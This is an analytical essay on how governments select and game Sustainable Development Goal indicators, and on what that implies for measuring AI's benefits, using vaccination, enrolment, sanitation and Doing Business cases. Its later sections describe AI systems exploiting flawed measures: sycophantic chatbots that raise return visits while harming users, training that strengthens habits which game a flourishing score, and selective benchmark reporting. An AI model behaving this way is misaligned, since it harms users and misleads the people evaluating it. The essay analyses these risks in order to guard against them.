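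Members of the UN Committee for Development Policy analysed all 220 reviews from 2017 to 2021. For two of those years, the committee's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* and *2021 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* give the number of reviews that addressed each goal. The table shows some of the goals addressed most and least often.

| Goal | 2020, out of 45 reviews | 2021, out of 41 reviews |
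|---|---|---|
| Poverty (1) | 42 | 41 |
| Health (3) | 44 | 41 |
| Jobs and growth (8) | 43 | 41 |
| Inequality (10) | 40 | 39 |
| Responsible consumption (12) | 37 | 37 |
| Climate action (13) | 39 | 39 |
| Life below water (14) | 33 | 26 |
| Life on land (15) | 39 | 32 |
| All 17 goals | 29 | 22 |

Some of the gap on life below water is legitimate, because landlocked countries have little to report about the sea. But that can't explain why the share of reviews covering life on land fell from 87% to 78%.

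These counts can also include reviews that say little about a goal. Inequality appears in 39 of the 41 reviews from 2021. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues note that recent reviews pay it more attention, but they still list it among the most neglected goals over the whole period. Governments tended to describe selected outcomes and support for vulnerable people. They wrote less about reforms that would upset more people, such as repealing discriminatory laws or regulating financial markets.

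*Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), a content analysis of reviews from 19 countries, examines which goals governments prioritize rather than which ones they mention. Governments of rich and poor countries alike put poverty and economic growth well ahead of the other goals, according to the GlobalGoals Project's *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020). This order is sensible for a poor country, but if nearly every government chooses it, the same goals will be neglected almost everywhere.

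Colombia took selection furthest when its government announced that its 2024 review would cover only one goal, on hunger. Forus' *A Decade of Accountability* reports that civil society groups there questioned the government's commitment to the other 16. Covering one goal has some merit because it leaves more room for analysis, and the Committee's main complaint is that reviews describe a lot and analyse little. The problem is that the government chose which goal it would be reviewed on.

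Some omissions are hard to explain by a lack of space. Only one of the 42 reviews from 2021 that Forus counts acknowledged that civil society had less freedom to operate, and none mentioned attacks on human rights defenders. Sourek's *Democracy and the 2030 Agenda* describes the decade since 2015 as one of democratic backsliding worldwide, including restrictions on civil society. At least some governments must therefore have had something to report and omitted it.

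### True figures that say little

The coordinating committee of the international agencies that compile SDG statistics says, in an annex to the IAEG-SDGs' review, that VNRs "did not systematically make effective use of available SDG data". According to Forus, only 43% of the countries that reported in 2022 gave information on whether data were available, a smaller share than in earlier years. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a government left out a figure because it was embarrassing or because nobody had collected it.

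A precise figure may not help much either. Azerbaijan's 2024 review reported that 82.3% of its consolidated budget spending in 2022 was aligned with national SDG goals and targets. The goals cover health, schools, roads, energy, policing and much else, so most of what any government buys will match one of them. The figure may be accurate, but it would include spending on a clinic with no doctors as well as spending on one that cures people.

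The agencies' annex also says that countries sometimes replaced global indicators arbitrarily, partly because they misunderstood country ownership. It gives no examples, but a government that switched back from counting "safely managed" water to counting "improved" sources could report a much better result without improving its water supply. Laos, by contrast, added an 18th goal on unexploded ordnance, which is sensible for a country with many unexploded bombs and takes nothing away from the other 17.

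Selective reporting is easiest when reviews don't refer to earlier ones. Of the 22 reviews in 2021 by countries that had presented before, only seven referred to an earlier review. In the other 15, a government could have left out a subject on which things had got worse, and only someone who read both documents would have noticed. More of the 2022 reviews referred to earlier ones. Jamaica did this well. Its 2018 review named six areas that needed work, including its statistics, and its 2022 review reported what had happened in each.

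### Whether the tone follows the results

Funk, Tönjes and colleagues, in *Finding common development paths in voluntary national reviews*, tested whether governments write more positively about the goals on which they do well. They used 232 reviews from 166 countries, published between 2016 and 2021. Three people labelled 2,079 sentences from the UN's own progress reports as positive, negative or neutral, and the team trained a language model on these labels. The model then assigned each sentence in the reviews to a goal and scored it as +1, −1 or 0. A review with ten sentences on hunger, of which four were positive, two negative and four neutral, would score

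$$\frac{4 - 2}{10} = 0.2$$

on that goal. This is close to the typical score across all the goals, 0.209, so governments sound moderately pleased with themselves.

The team compared these scores with countries' results on each goal, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it takes every pair of countries and counts the pairs in which the two rankings agree, $C$, and disagree, $D$:

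$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

For hunger, tau was 0.114, which means that the country with the better result also had the more positive tone in about 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For gender equality, tau was −0.124, so the country with the better result had the more positive tone in only about 44% of pairs. The goal on cities had a weak positive correlation. None of the other 14 goals had a correlation significant at the 5% level.

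The study establishes that the tone of a review is a poor guide to how well a country is doing, but not that governments are misleading their readers. Funk and colleagues call the results "official UN" scores, but they come from SDSN's unofficial index, and they measure a country's level rather than its improvement. A poor country that has just halved hunger has good news to report despite a low score, while a rich one with excellent hospitals may have only its waiting lists to write about, which would fit the correlation of −0.361 for health among developed markets. Comparing tone with the change since a country's previous review would be a fairer test.

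Governments do admit failure, at least when many others are failing too. In most of the 2024 reviews, they "sounded the alarm on slow progress", particularly on climate, poverty and inequality, according to IISD's *Progressing National SDG Implementation 2024*, a yearly check by a coalition of civil society organisations. These are serious admissions, though a minister can more easily blame a pandemic or a war for slow progress than for new restrictions on protest.

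### What the process is good for

The most useful part of a review may be preparing it. The health ministry, the finance ministry and the statistical office have to agree on which figures to use in a single document, which in many countries they rarely had a reason to do before. The IAEG-SDGs calls the VNR process key to getting statisticians and policymakers to work together, and reports that in several countries the arrangements made for a review improved how data were brought together.

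Some countries' reviews have improved with repetition. Laos's first review, in 2018, was mostly narrative. Its second compared each national indicator with a baseline, and its third, in 2024, also assessed whether the country was on course. UN DESA's *2025 VNR Synthesis Report* (2025) finds that the 35 reviews from that year relied more on evidence than earlier ones. UN DESA is not a neutral judge, because it runs the workshops that prepare countries to write the reviews, but the Committee for Development Policy also found considerable improvement between 2018 and 2022.

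The review process has allowed civil society groups to take part, though often only to a limited extent. In 2022, 41 of 44 countries described consulting people outside government. In Mexico, civil society had a seat on one of the committees that oversee SDG work but could not find out what was in the country's 2024 review. Many groups write parallel reports, which have no formal place at the forum. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Analysis of the voluntary National reviews* (2023) recommends letting groups present these reports there. It also recommends that more countries have a partner country examine their reviews, and that every country use what it learns in later policy.

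Officials may be franker when their remarks can't be attributed to them. In 2025 the German government brought together six countries that were preparing reviews to discuss, among other things, how to make the reviews more honest. Rosentreter and Jungcurt report that several of the meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. Such meetings probably help an official who wants to admit a failure and needs to know how another country did so, but the public benefits only if the admission then appears in the review.

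### Checking a figure without controlling it

Countries also have a say in what others publish about them. The IAEG-SDGs holds that a country should be able to review and validate international data about itself, especially data that an agency has modelled or adjusted. There is a good case for this, because a national statistician may spot that an agency has used an outdated census or confused two definitions, and some national statistical offices say they cannot see how agencies have changed their data.

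But a government that could approve every figure could also block the ones it disliked. If inequality were rising, it might question the method, ask for more time, and then question the reply. Delaying a figure would be almost as useful to the government as refusing it, since a figure published after an election does it little political damage.

The two-week deadline for replies at least prevents a government from blocking a figure by ignoring it. Objections are harder to handle, and the right response depends on whether an objection identifies an error or disputes a definition. If a country shows that the agency used the wrong population count, the agency should correct the figure. If the country thinks the definition of poverty is unfair, the agency should publish the figure with the objection beside it. A third party will sometimes have to decide which kind an objection is, since neither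 the government nor the agency is well placed to do so.

### Companies and the goals they choose

Companies also report on their contribution to the SDGs, and they have even more freedom than governments because they can publish a report online without facing the 15 minutes of questions that a minister must. In 2022, when the Committee for Development Policy consulted researchers who study the reviews, participants warned of "corporate capture" of the goals as governments and businesses grew closer.

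With 17 goals to choose from, almost any company can find one that it serves. A brewery that installs efficient boilers can report progress on climate action and leave out the health goal, which includes a target on the harmful use of alcohol. Everything in its report could be true, and readers would still learn nothing about the main way the company affects people's health.

Google's research brief *AI in Action*, which counts uses of AI for the SDGs, is an example of self-reporting by an AI company. Google and its research partners decided what to count, and they included only the social sector, leaving out the commercial products through which most people encounter Google's AI. An outsider can check whether a listed project exists, but not how many similar projects failed.

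A report can favor successes without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who write it hear about successes from the teams responsible, who are happy to describe them. Someone would have to look for the failures, and few companies give anyone that job.

Even an honest figure can depend heavily on the counting rule. In September 2026 news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. The next month Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the real figure was nearer $50 billion. The higher figure included the full value of sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $60, the developer can record the same sale as $100 or as the $40 it receives.

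Revenue is relatively easy to define because accountants have written rules for it, but no such rules exist for "people helped." An AI company that supplies a model to a hospital network could count the doctors who use it, the patients they treat, or everyone nearby who could be treated. The last number might be a hundred times the first. An impact report should therefore state its counting rule next to each headline figure and give the figure under the main alternative rule.

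### What an AI company's review would need

The simplest improvement on the VNR would be a fixed list of questions that the company did not write. The questions might cover effects on learning, work, loneliness and physical safety, both for users and for people who never chose to use the product. A company would answer each question or give a reason for leaving it blank: the question doesn't apply, nobody has measured the effect, or the company has a figure and won't publish it. Readers would then know why an answer was missing. At present, when a company's report leaves out loneliness, they can't tell whether the company looked into it.

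The list should stay the same from one report to the next, and each report should repeat the previous year's answers. Companies could add questions of their own, as Laos added a goal, but not replace any on the list. A short list is better, because a company that has to answer 200 questions will answer them shallowly, and the bad news will be hard to find.

Outsiders would also need to check some of the answers against the AI company's records, because nobody outside the company can reconstruct what its users asked last month. By contrast, a researcher who doubts a government's claim about forests can look at satellite images, and one who doubts its literacy rate can test a sample of adults.

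An auditor with access to users' conversations could check a company's claims about them with a small sample, but would have to draw the sample themselves rather than let the company do it. If a company claims that 30% of conversations on its product are about learning, the auditor could pick 1,000 at random, with names removed, and classify them independently. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Classifying the conversations would also reveal the judgements behind the company's figure, such as whether a pupil's request for a finished essay counts as learning.

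When outsiders publish their own findings about a company, it should have the same rights as a country, and errors should be handled differently from disagreements. If researchers report that an AI tutor set back the weakest readers, its developer might point out that they tested a version it had already withdrawn, and the researchers should correct that before publishing. If the developer thinks the reading test was too hard, the researchers should print its comment and publish anyway. A two-week limit for reviewing the draft would be fairer to a large AI company than to a small statistical office, since the company can afford to have someone read it.

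Questions from peers might work better among companies than among governments. Diplomats have reasons to be gentle, because their own country will be presenting in a year or two and they may need the other country's vote before then. AI companies are competitors, and each has staff who know which figures a rival would rather not discuss. Some of their questions would be unfair, but written answers, published within a month, would let readers judge that. They would also prevent a company from avoiding questions by using up the time available.

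## How indicators are gamed

Gaming an indicator means interfering with its measurement so that the result looks better than the outcome it stands for. This goes further than leaving a bad figure out of a government's SDG review, because the omitted figure is unchanged and anyone can still look it up.

A health ministry could game a vaccination indicator in four ways. It could falsify data by reporting injections that nobody gave. It could suppress data by withholding a survey that found fewer vaccinated children. It could move nurses to vaccination from work that no indicator covers, which would raise the vaccination rate but might not improve children's health. Or it could shape the index by persuading the agency that compiles it to count children as vaccinated after one dose instead of three.

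False reporting and diverted effort need different remedies. By visiting the children, an auditor can catch a clinic that reports vaccinations it never gave. But the auditor would find nothing wrong at a clinic where the nurses vaccinated everyone and stopped treating malaria to make time for it.

### Paying for reported vaccinations

Vaccination coverage is an SDG indicator, and the best evidence that governments have falsified coverage figures predates the SDGs. In 2000 GAVI, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). GAVI relied on the governments' own reports to count the children.

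A later study in *The Lancet* compared official figures with household surveys from 1986 to 2006. Official reports implied that nearly 14 million more children had been immunised in the countries that received the payments, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*. GAVI had paid about $290 million, and the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. But the study could not show that the money caused the gap. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, objected that the surveys must have differed in many ways, and that the researchers had tested only one explanation, whether a country had an agreement with GAVI.

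Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, dealt with part of this objection by using the measles vaccine as a comparison. Careless record-keeping should distort the figures for both vaccines, but a payment for DTP3 should mainly distort the figures for DTP3. With 91 surveys from 41 African countries, they estimated

$$\Delta O = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 D + \beta_4 (A \times D) + \varepsilon$$

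where $\Delta O$ is the change in official coverage and $\Delta S$ the change in the surveys. $A$ is 1 from the year 2000 and 0 before it, and $D$ is 1 for DTP3 and 0 for measles. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_4$. It measures how much faster official DTP3 coverage grew once the payments began, beyond what the surveys support and beyond what happened with measles.

In the simpler comparison of levels, the gap by which official DTP3 coverage exceeded survey estimates widened by 4.6% after 2000, which was 2.3% more than for measles, according to slides by Sandefur and Glassman. About half of the widening therefore also occurred with the measles vaccine, which earned no bonus. The equation above, which uses changes over time, gives a larger effect of 4.5% a year. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* summarises the result as a 5% overestimate of coverage.

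This is compatible with the *Lancet* result, which sounds much worse, because GAVI paid for the increase in coverage, not the total. If coverage actually rises from 60% to 66% and the ministry reports 69%, it has overstated coverage by about 5% and the increase by 50%.

Surveys can be wrong too, since parents forget which injections a child has had. United Nations University has investigated whether survey errors explain a similar disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines. But forgetfulness is a weak explanation for the GAVI result, because parents had no reason to become more forgetful about DTP3 in the year the payments began.

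### When the government is the one misled

Sandefur and Glassman found a different problem in schools, where the government's own staff were probably misreporting. Several African countries abolished school fees and instead funded schools through a central grant for each pupil. A school could then get more money by listing more names. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of children enrolled in primary school.

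| | Official records | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | +16.9 | +1.9 |
| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | +36.9 | +38.1 |
| Average of the African cases | +12.9 | +9.8 |
| Average elsewhere | +3.8 | +4.5 |

Before countries abolished fees, official records and surveys differed by only 2.4 points on average. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points.

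Kenya looks like the clearest example of cheating, but its figures may have a more innocent explanation. In 1998 its enrolment rate was 56.4% in official records and 82.3% in the survey, so the records missed many pupils. Some of the later rise in official enrolment may have come from schools listing children who were already attending. In Tanzania, which abolished fees in 2001, official and survey figures showed almost the same increase, so per-pupil grants do not always distort enrolment counts.

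Two sources can also disagree without gaming. Between 2000 and 2007, Tanzania's official price index rose by 5.7% a year, while prices from household surveys rose by 9.8%. Using the survey prices lowers the country's growth in GDP per person, another SDG indicator, from 4.2% a year to 1.8%. Price indices like this one mostly follow urban markets, so the official figure could be an honest mistake. The vaccination case is more convincing evidence of gaming because the gap widened when the money arrived, and widened most for the vaccine tied to the payments.

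### India's toilets

The SDGs call for an end to open defecation by 2030. In October 2014, Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the Swachh Bharat (Clean India) Mission to end the practice in India within five years. Households that built a toilet could claim 12,000 rupees. *A cluster-randomized multi-level intervention to increase latrine use* reports that by March 2019 the mission claimed more than 92 million new latrines and coverage of about 98.9%.

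The National Family Health Survey, a large household survey, found toilet coverage well below 98.9%. *Prevalence and burden of no-toilet households in India* reports that the share of households without a toilet fell from 39.8% in 2016 to 17.8% in 2021, a large improvement in five years. In Bihar, almost 38% of households still had no toilet.

Local research helps to show where the official numbers went wrong. In the part of Jharkhand covered by *The process, outcomes and context of the sanitation change*, official records had coverage rising from 7% to 100%. The researchers' own surveys had it rising from 15% to 88%. The records thus understated the starting point and overstated the end, which turned a gain of 73 percentage points into one of 93. *Understanding Open Defecation in the Age of Swachh Bharat Abhiyan* cites a study in which only one in eight villages declared open-defecation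 free in 2018 had universal coverage. (That is a demanding standard, since a village with one household left out would fail it.)

Even an accurate count of toilets would overstate the change in behaviour. In the Jharkhand study, 85% of households with a working toilet used it consistently, and only about 75% of all households both had one and did so. A systematic review cited in the latrine-use paper found that use rose by 5.8% for every 10% increase in coverage. The mission campaigned for people to use their toilets, but it paid households once the toilet was built, and its headline figure was the number of toilets built.

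The household survey may also miss some of this. *Measuring open defecation in India using survey questions* points out that the survey asks a single question about everybody in the home. A separate study found that 21% of people who owned a latrine in rural parts of five northern states still defecated in the open. The survey could easily record a household as using its toilet even if one member, such as the grandfather, still defecates in the open.

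### What happened to the survey

In July 2023 the Indian health ministry suspended K.S. James, the director of the institute that runs the survey. Unnamed sources told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the government had already asked him to resign because it was unhappy with some of the data, including the figures on open defecation. A government note cited charges against him. More than 800 academics questioned the suspension, according to Frontline magazine, and the international association of population scientists, IUSSP (2023), said it was distressed. James submitted his resignation in August. The Wire reported that the ministry revoked the suspension in October and accepted the resignation hours later.

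The public evidence doesn't establish why the ministry suspended him. The sanitation figures had already been published, so suspending him couldn't hide them. The greater danger is to the next survey, because a statistician who believes the figures led to the suspension may soften an awkward result without being asked.

The first fact sheets from that next survey left out sanitation. Ministry sources told The Pioneer (*NFHS-6 indicators not omitted*, 2026) that other national surveys and administrative systems already track it, and that a fuller report would follow. They said anaemia figures were missing because the ministry had doubts about finger-prick blood samples and would use a different survey that draws blood from a vein. The reason for omitting anaemia is good, since a better method will replace a weak one. The reason for omitting sanitation is weaker, because the household survey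 had contradicted the administrative systems. If the fuller report includes sanitation, the figures will only have been delayed.

A government can benefit just by delaying the release of an unfavourable figure. ISAS's *Politicisation of Data Under the Modi Regime* (2019) gives an example from outside the SDGs. After India cancelled its large banknotes in 2016, the government expected at least 20% of the cash never to return to the banks. The true figure was 0.7%, but the central bank published it only in September 2017, after that year's main state elections. ISAS finds it implausible that counting the notes took so long.

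### Changing the index itself

The best-documented case of insiders changing an index's results comes from Doing Business, not from the SDGs. Doing Business was a World Bank ranking of how easy each country made it to start and run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how false data entered those editions. Lawyers hired by the Bank reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff for the investigation.

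In October 2017 the finished draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was trying to raise capital from its members, including China.

Senior staff first looked for a change of method that would raise China's rank. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would have lifted other countries too. So a few managers searched for individual data points open to "reasonable question". They changed three, and one change gave China more credit for a law that experts disagreed about. No other country had a similar law, so no other country's score changed. China gained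 nearly one point and seven places, which put it back at 78th.

Changes to the other edition, for 2020, raised one country's score and lowered another's. In the draft, Jordan had improved most. An official named Simeon Djankov had staff check Jordan's figures, and when these proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan. Djankov also distrusted Azerbaijan's government. He had the team ignore three of its reforms, and brought forward a change of method after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

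Several of those involved dispute this account. Georgieva, who had by then moved to the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings as they related to her (IMF (2021)). The Fund's board reviewed the evidence and said it "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, according to Fortune's *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021). Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, but emails and building-access records contradicted him. He defended his Azerbaijan decisions as correct, and Machen and colleagues accept that some of the changes he ordered were plausibly justifiable, because the team had few written rules.

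Most of the damage came from judgement calls that each looked defensible. Ranking also made small changes matter more, because a change of less than one point moved a country seven places. The custodians of the SDG indicators make similar judgements every year, though the official system publishes no overall ranking of countries.

### Goodhart's law

Rewarding a measure usually weakens its link with the outcome it is meant to track, and this can happen even if everyone is honest. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, is too strong. Official vaccination figures, for example, still contained a lot of information after GAVI began basing payments on them.

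One mechanism is selection. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value $V$ and an error $E$. The two are independent, both average zero, both have the same variance, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the true value behind a score $s$ is

$$E[V \mid V + E = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

A case that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5. The rest of its score is, on average, luck, so choosing the highest scorers selects for luck as well as true value.

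The other mechanism is strategy, in which people move effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. Suppose a clinic has 16 hours of nursing time a day to divide between vaccination, which is measured, and other care, which is not. The benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it. With 8 hours on each, the total benefit is about 5.7, of which vaccination contributes 2.8. If the clinic puts all 16 hours into vaccination, the measured benefit rises 41% to 4, but the total benefit falls 29% to 4.

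Something similar seems to have happened under the Millennium Development Goals, which tracked primary but not secondary school enrolment. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues) examined 114 countries and found that governments shifted towards primary enrolment and away from secondary. The shift was smaller where governments were more accountable to their citizens. Putting primary school first may be a sensible choice for a poor country, so the shift is not misconduct in itself. Some of the rise in primary enrolment could also be false reporting of the kind that Sandefur and Glassman found, but that would not explain why secondary enrolment suffered.

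Retesting helps when results were selected for their high scores, because the luck that raised those scores is unlikely to repeat. It doesn't help when a clinic raises its score strategically, by concentrating on vaccinations because they are measured, since the clinic really has vaccinated the children and will score just as well the second time.

### Gaming measures of AI

An AI developer can benefit from selecting its best score without intending to. Suppose a company builds 20 equally good versions of a model, and their benchmark scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above the models' true level. If the company publishes only that score, it reports a real test result that overstates the model's ability. If the benchmark questions are public, they may also have been in the model's training data, in which case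 part of the score measures memorization.

Gaming is harder to spot in AI than in a clinic because a developer can change the product and the measure together. A company that reports how many people its assistant has helped could have it ask "Did this help?" only when the user already sounds pleased. The share of yes answers would then rise without anyone falsifying data.

A chatbot can also become more popular while its effect on users gets worse. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and others, which assigned people to more or less sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots were more likely to return to them, and ended up less satisfied with their in-person contact with other people. A developer that judged its chatbot by return visits would have chosen the more sycophantic version.

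Measuring flourishing directly may not solve this, because a measure is much more likely to be gamed when a system pursues it than when people only report it. Ruan and colleagues suggest an objective, $R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$, that would have an AI system pursue flourishing ($F$) alongside profit ($\Pi$).

Suppose a survey measures users' flourishing two weeks after each conversation with a chatbot. One of the chatbot's habits is to encourage lonely users to rebuild old friendships. This improves their lives by 2 points, but friendships take time, so the survey records a gain of only 1. Another habit is to keep users company every evening. This makes their lives worse by 1 point over a year, but they feel better at first, so the survey records a gain of 3. If evaluators only report the results, they will be wrong about both habits, but the chatbot's behavior won't change. If developers train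 the chatbot to raise the score, the survey's errors will cause harm, because training will strengthen the second habit and weaken the first.

Training also searches through far more possibilities than a ministry could. In the bell-curve example, half of a high score is real, so a harder search finds better behaviour along with more error. But when large errors are more common than large real gains, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and a harder search adds little besides more error.

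Giving flourishing more weight does not prevent gaming, because the system gains more from every flaw in the measure $F$ as the weight $\beta$ rises. Training makes the problem worse because it needs quick feedback. Surveys are slow, so developers would rely on records such as messages sent or days absent from work, which a system can influence without improving anyone's life.

Ruan and colleagues recognise much of this. They offer their measure "not as a ready-made universal reward function" but as an aid to decisions, yet they conclude by arguing for embedding flourishing directly in the objectives of AI systems. Their caution is better supported than this proposal. Until someone has tested how the measure behaves when AI systems are optimised to score well on it, it seems wiser to use it to judge finished systems and keep it out of their training.

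### Defences and what they cost

Independent surveys did most to expose the cases about vaccines, schools and toilets, but they are expensive and lack local detail. Tanzania's routine farm statistics cover about 10,000 villages every year, while its most thorough household survey covers about 250 villages every two years. Such a survey can show that a national total is wrong but usually not which district inflated it. Sandefur and Glassman therefore suggest designing surveys to check official records, with bigger samples linked to the schools and clinics that supply the data. A survey could also check an AI company's claims, provided that the company neither runs the survey nor can dismiss the person who does. The suspension in India, whatever its true cause, shows why protection from dismissal matters.

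Another defence is to separate payment from reporting. Under GAVI's original scheme, the countries receiving the money supplied the only evidence that they had earned it. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014) reports that GAVI later tightened its verification requirements for performance payments, and that experience at a World Bank health fund suggested independent checks were not too expensive. A commentary from the Center for Global Development also warned against reading the *Lancet* study as a case against paying for results at all. That seems right, because the money may have got more children vaccinated even while it inflated the count. However, checking before paying means that honest countries wait longer for their money.

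The people who produce a measure can have a financial interest in it too. The World Bank sold advice to governments, including advice on how to improve in the areas that Doing Business ranked, and most of the staff interviewed raised this as a conflict of interest. A firm that tests AI models and also sells their developers advice on passing the tests would have the same conflict. Banning firms from doing both would reduce evaluators' income, and someone else would have to replace it.

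Audits work best when there are written rules to audit against. Machen and colleagues recommend formal procedures, routine outside checks, publication of the underlying data, and keeping draft rankings within the team until they are final. They also recommend protecting staff who object, because employees had feared for their jobs and raised concerns with management only after Djankov had left. Without such protection, an audit may come very late. The inquiry's findings appeared in the World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), almost four years after the altered China ranking, and some evidence was lost because the Bank wiped the phones of departing staff. An AI company should therefore record every version it tests and every change to its counting rules as they happen, which takes little effort, because it can't recreate that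 record later.

None of these cases tested rotating or undisclosed measures, so the argument for them is mostly theoretical. If governments had not known whether primary or secondary enrolment would count, they would have had less reason to neglect either. For AI benchmarks, an outside body could keep the questions secret, use them once and then publish them. This would prevent memorising and let developers object to bad questions afterwards. But somebody would have to write new questions for every round, and scores from different rounds would be hard to compare. Secrecy would be a poor choice for outcome measures such as loneliness or reading, because the public should know what society is asking of AI.

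A cheaper option is to deliberately track a similar measure that earns no reward, as happened by accident with the measles data. A school authority that pays for an AI tutor based on scores from one reading test could give a sample of pupils a different reading test that doesn't affect payment. If both tests use the same scale and the pupils gain 10 points on the first but only 2 on the second, most of the improvement is probably in taking the first test rather than in reading.

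## Separating AI's effect from everything else

Even a reading test that nobody has gamed can't show why scores changed. If scores rise in the year after a school buys an AI tutor, the cause could be the tutor, a better head teacher or a winter with less flu. SDG indicators don't have to separate these causes, but a measure of whether AI benefits society does. This is the main limit on what designers of such a measure can borrow from the SDGs.

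### Taking credit for a trend

Governments and donors often claim credit for national trends without knowing what would have happened anyway. The Millennium Development Goals measured progress on poverty from 1990, ten years before governments committed to the aim, so earlier progress counted towards it. The UN's final report still said the effort behind the goals had produced the most successful anti-poverty movement in history. Much of the fall in poverty took place in China, whose economy had been growing quickly since the 1980s. The goals may well have helped in other countries, for example by attracting aid, but the global poverty rate can't show how much.

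GAVI's payments for vaccinations had the same problem. The alliance paid for each "additional" child vaccinated, which meant more children than before, not more than there would have been without the money. Clinics would probably have reached some of them anyway, so GAVI could not have learned what its payments had achieved even from honest reports.

A sudden change is easier to attribute to a policy than a gradual one. Toilet coverage in the surveyed part of Jharkhand rose so steeply during India's sanitation campaign that rising incomes alone can hardly explain it. Timing is less useful for isolating AI's effect. ChatGPT appeared when countries were recovering from a pandemic and prices were rising fast, and people adopted it over several years, so national figures contain no sudden change that can be clearly linked to it.

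### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues describe Return on Flourishing, their ratio of benefit to cost, as a counterfactual measure. But written out in full, the formula is

$$RoF = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

where $F_t$ is flourishing before the system arrives, $F_{t+1}$ is flourishing afterwards and $C_t$ is the resources invested. This only subtracts before from after. If a company introduces AI in the same year that it raises wages, the formula credits the AI with the effect of both.

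In another equation in the same paper, the change in flourishing depends on the AI system, the institutions around it and the wider environment. The ratio mistakenly counts the whole change as the return on the AI system.

Suppose that people who adopt an AI assistant become more satisfied with their lives over a year, from 6.0 to 6.3 on a scale of 0 to 10. Similar people who don't adopt it go from 6.0 to 6.2. The simple change for adopters is 0.3. But the non-adopters gained 0.2 without the assistant, and the adopters would probably have gained about as much, which leaves 0.1:

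$$RoF_{\text{compared}} = \frac{(6.3 - 6.0) - (6.2 - 6.0)}{C} = \frac{0.1}{C}$$

Whatever the assistant cost, the original formula makes it look three times as good.

The true effect on adopters is at most 0.1 if two assumptions hold. The first is that adopters would have gained at least as much as non-adopters if the assistant had not existed. This is plausible if adopters' lives were already improving, for example because they had just been promoted, but not if they turned to the assistant because they were in trouble. The second is that the assistant did not improve the lives of non-adopters. If adopters passed on its advice to their neighbours, part of the neighbours' gain came from AI, and the true effect could be larger than 0.1. The survey must also have followed the same people throughout, since the adopters' average would rise if the unhappy ones stopped answering.

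The comparison can even show a benefit where there is only harm. Suppose everyone would have gained 0.3 without the assistant. Adopters still gain 0.3, but they call their friends less often, so the friends gain only 0.2. The comparison then shows a gain of 0.1, although the assistant helped nobody and left the friends worse off.

A difference of 0.1 is also hard to tell from chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 from one year to the next, a study with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.22. To detect a true difference of 0.1 four times out of five, researchers would need about 5,000 people in each group.

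Comparing measurements from before and after people use an AI can overstate or understate its effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave some American students an AI well-being app for six weeks and put others on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students were getting to know each other, so the change among students with the app would have overstated what the app did. Flourishing stayed level among students with the app and fell slightly among those without it. The original formula would therefore have given the app a return on flourishing of about zero, even though it may have prevented a decline.

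Ruan and colleagues include a comparison group in their example of an imaginary service company and recommend comparison groups for future trials, but in another passage they ask businesses only to assess flourishing before and after adoption. The easiest fix is to build the comparison into the formula, so that a company can't calculate its return without a comparison group.

### Designs that can identify an effect

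In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to study with or without AI tools, in two sessions about a week apart. Those with AI learned more, although both groups spent the same average time learning. Asking the users would have been cheaper but less reliable. Although 88% said AI helped, a student can't know how much she would have learned without it.

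A company that plans to give AI to everyone can still run a useful comparison if it staggers the introduction. Ruan and colleagues suggest introducing AI over twelve months and comparing the business units that have it with those still waiting. Suppose a third of the units start in January, a third in May and a third in September. Until the end of August, the company can compare the January units with units that have no AI. After that every unit has it, so the company can't directly measure effects that take longer than eight months to appear.

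The company should choose the order at random, or the keenest managers will go first. Waiting can also affect the comparison group. Workers who know they will get AI in September may spend the summer worrying about their jobs, which would lower their well-being and make AI look better than it is.

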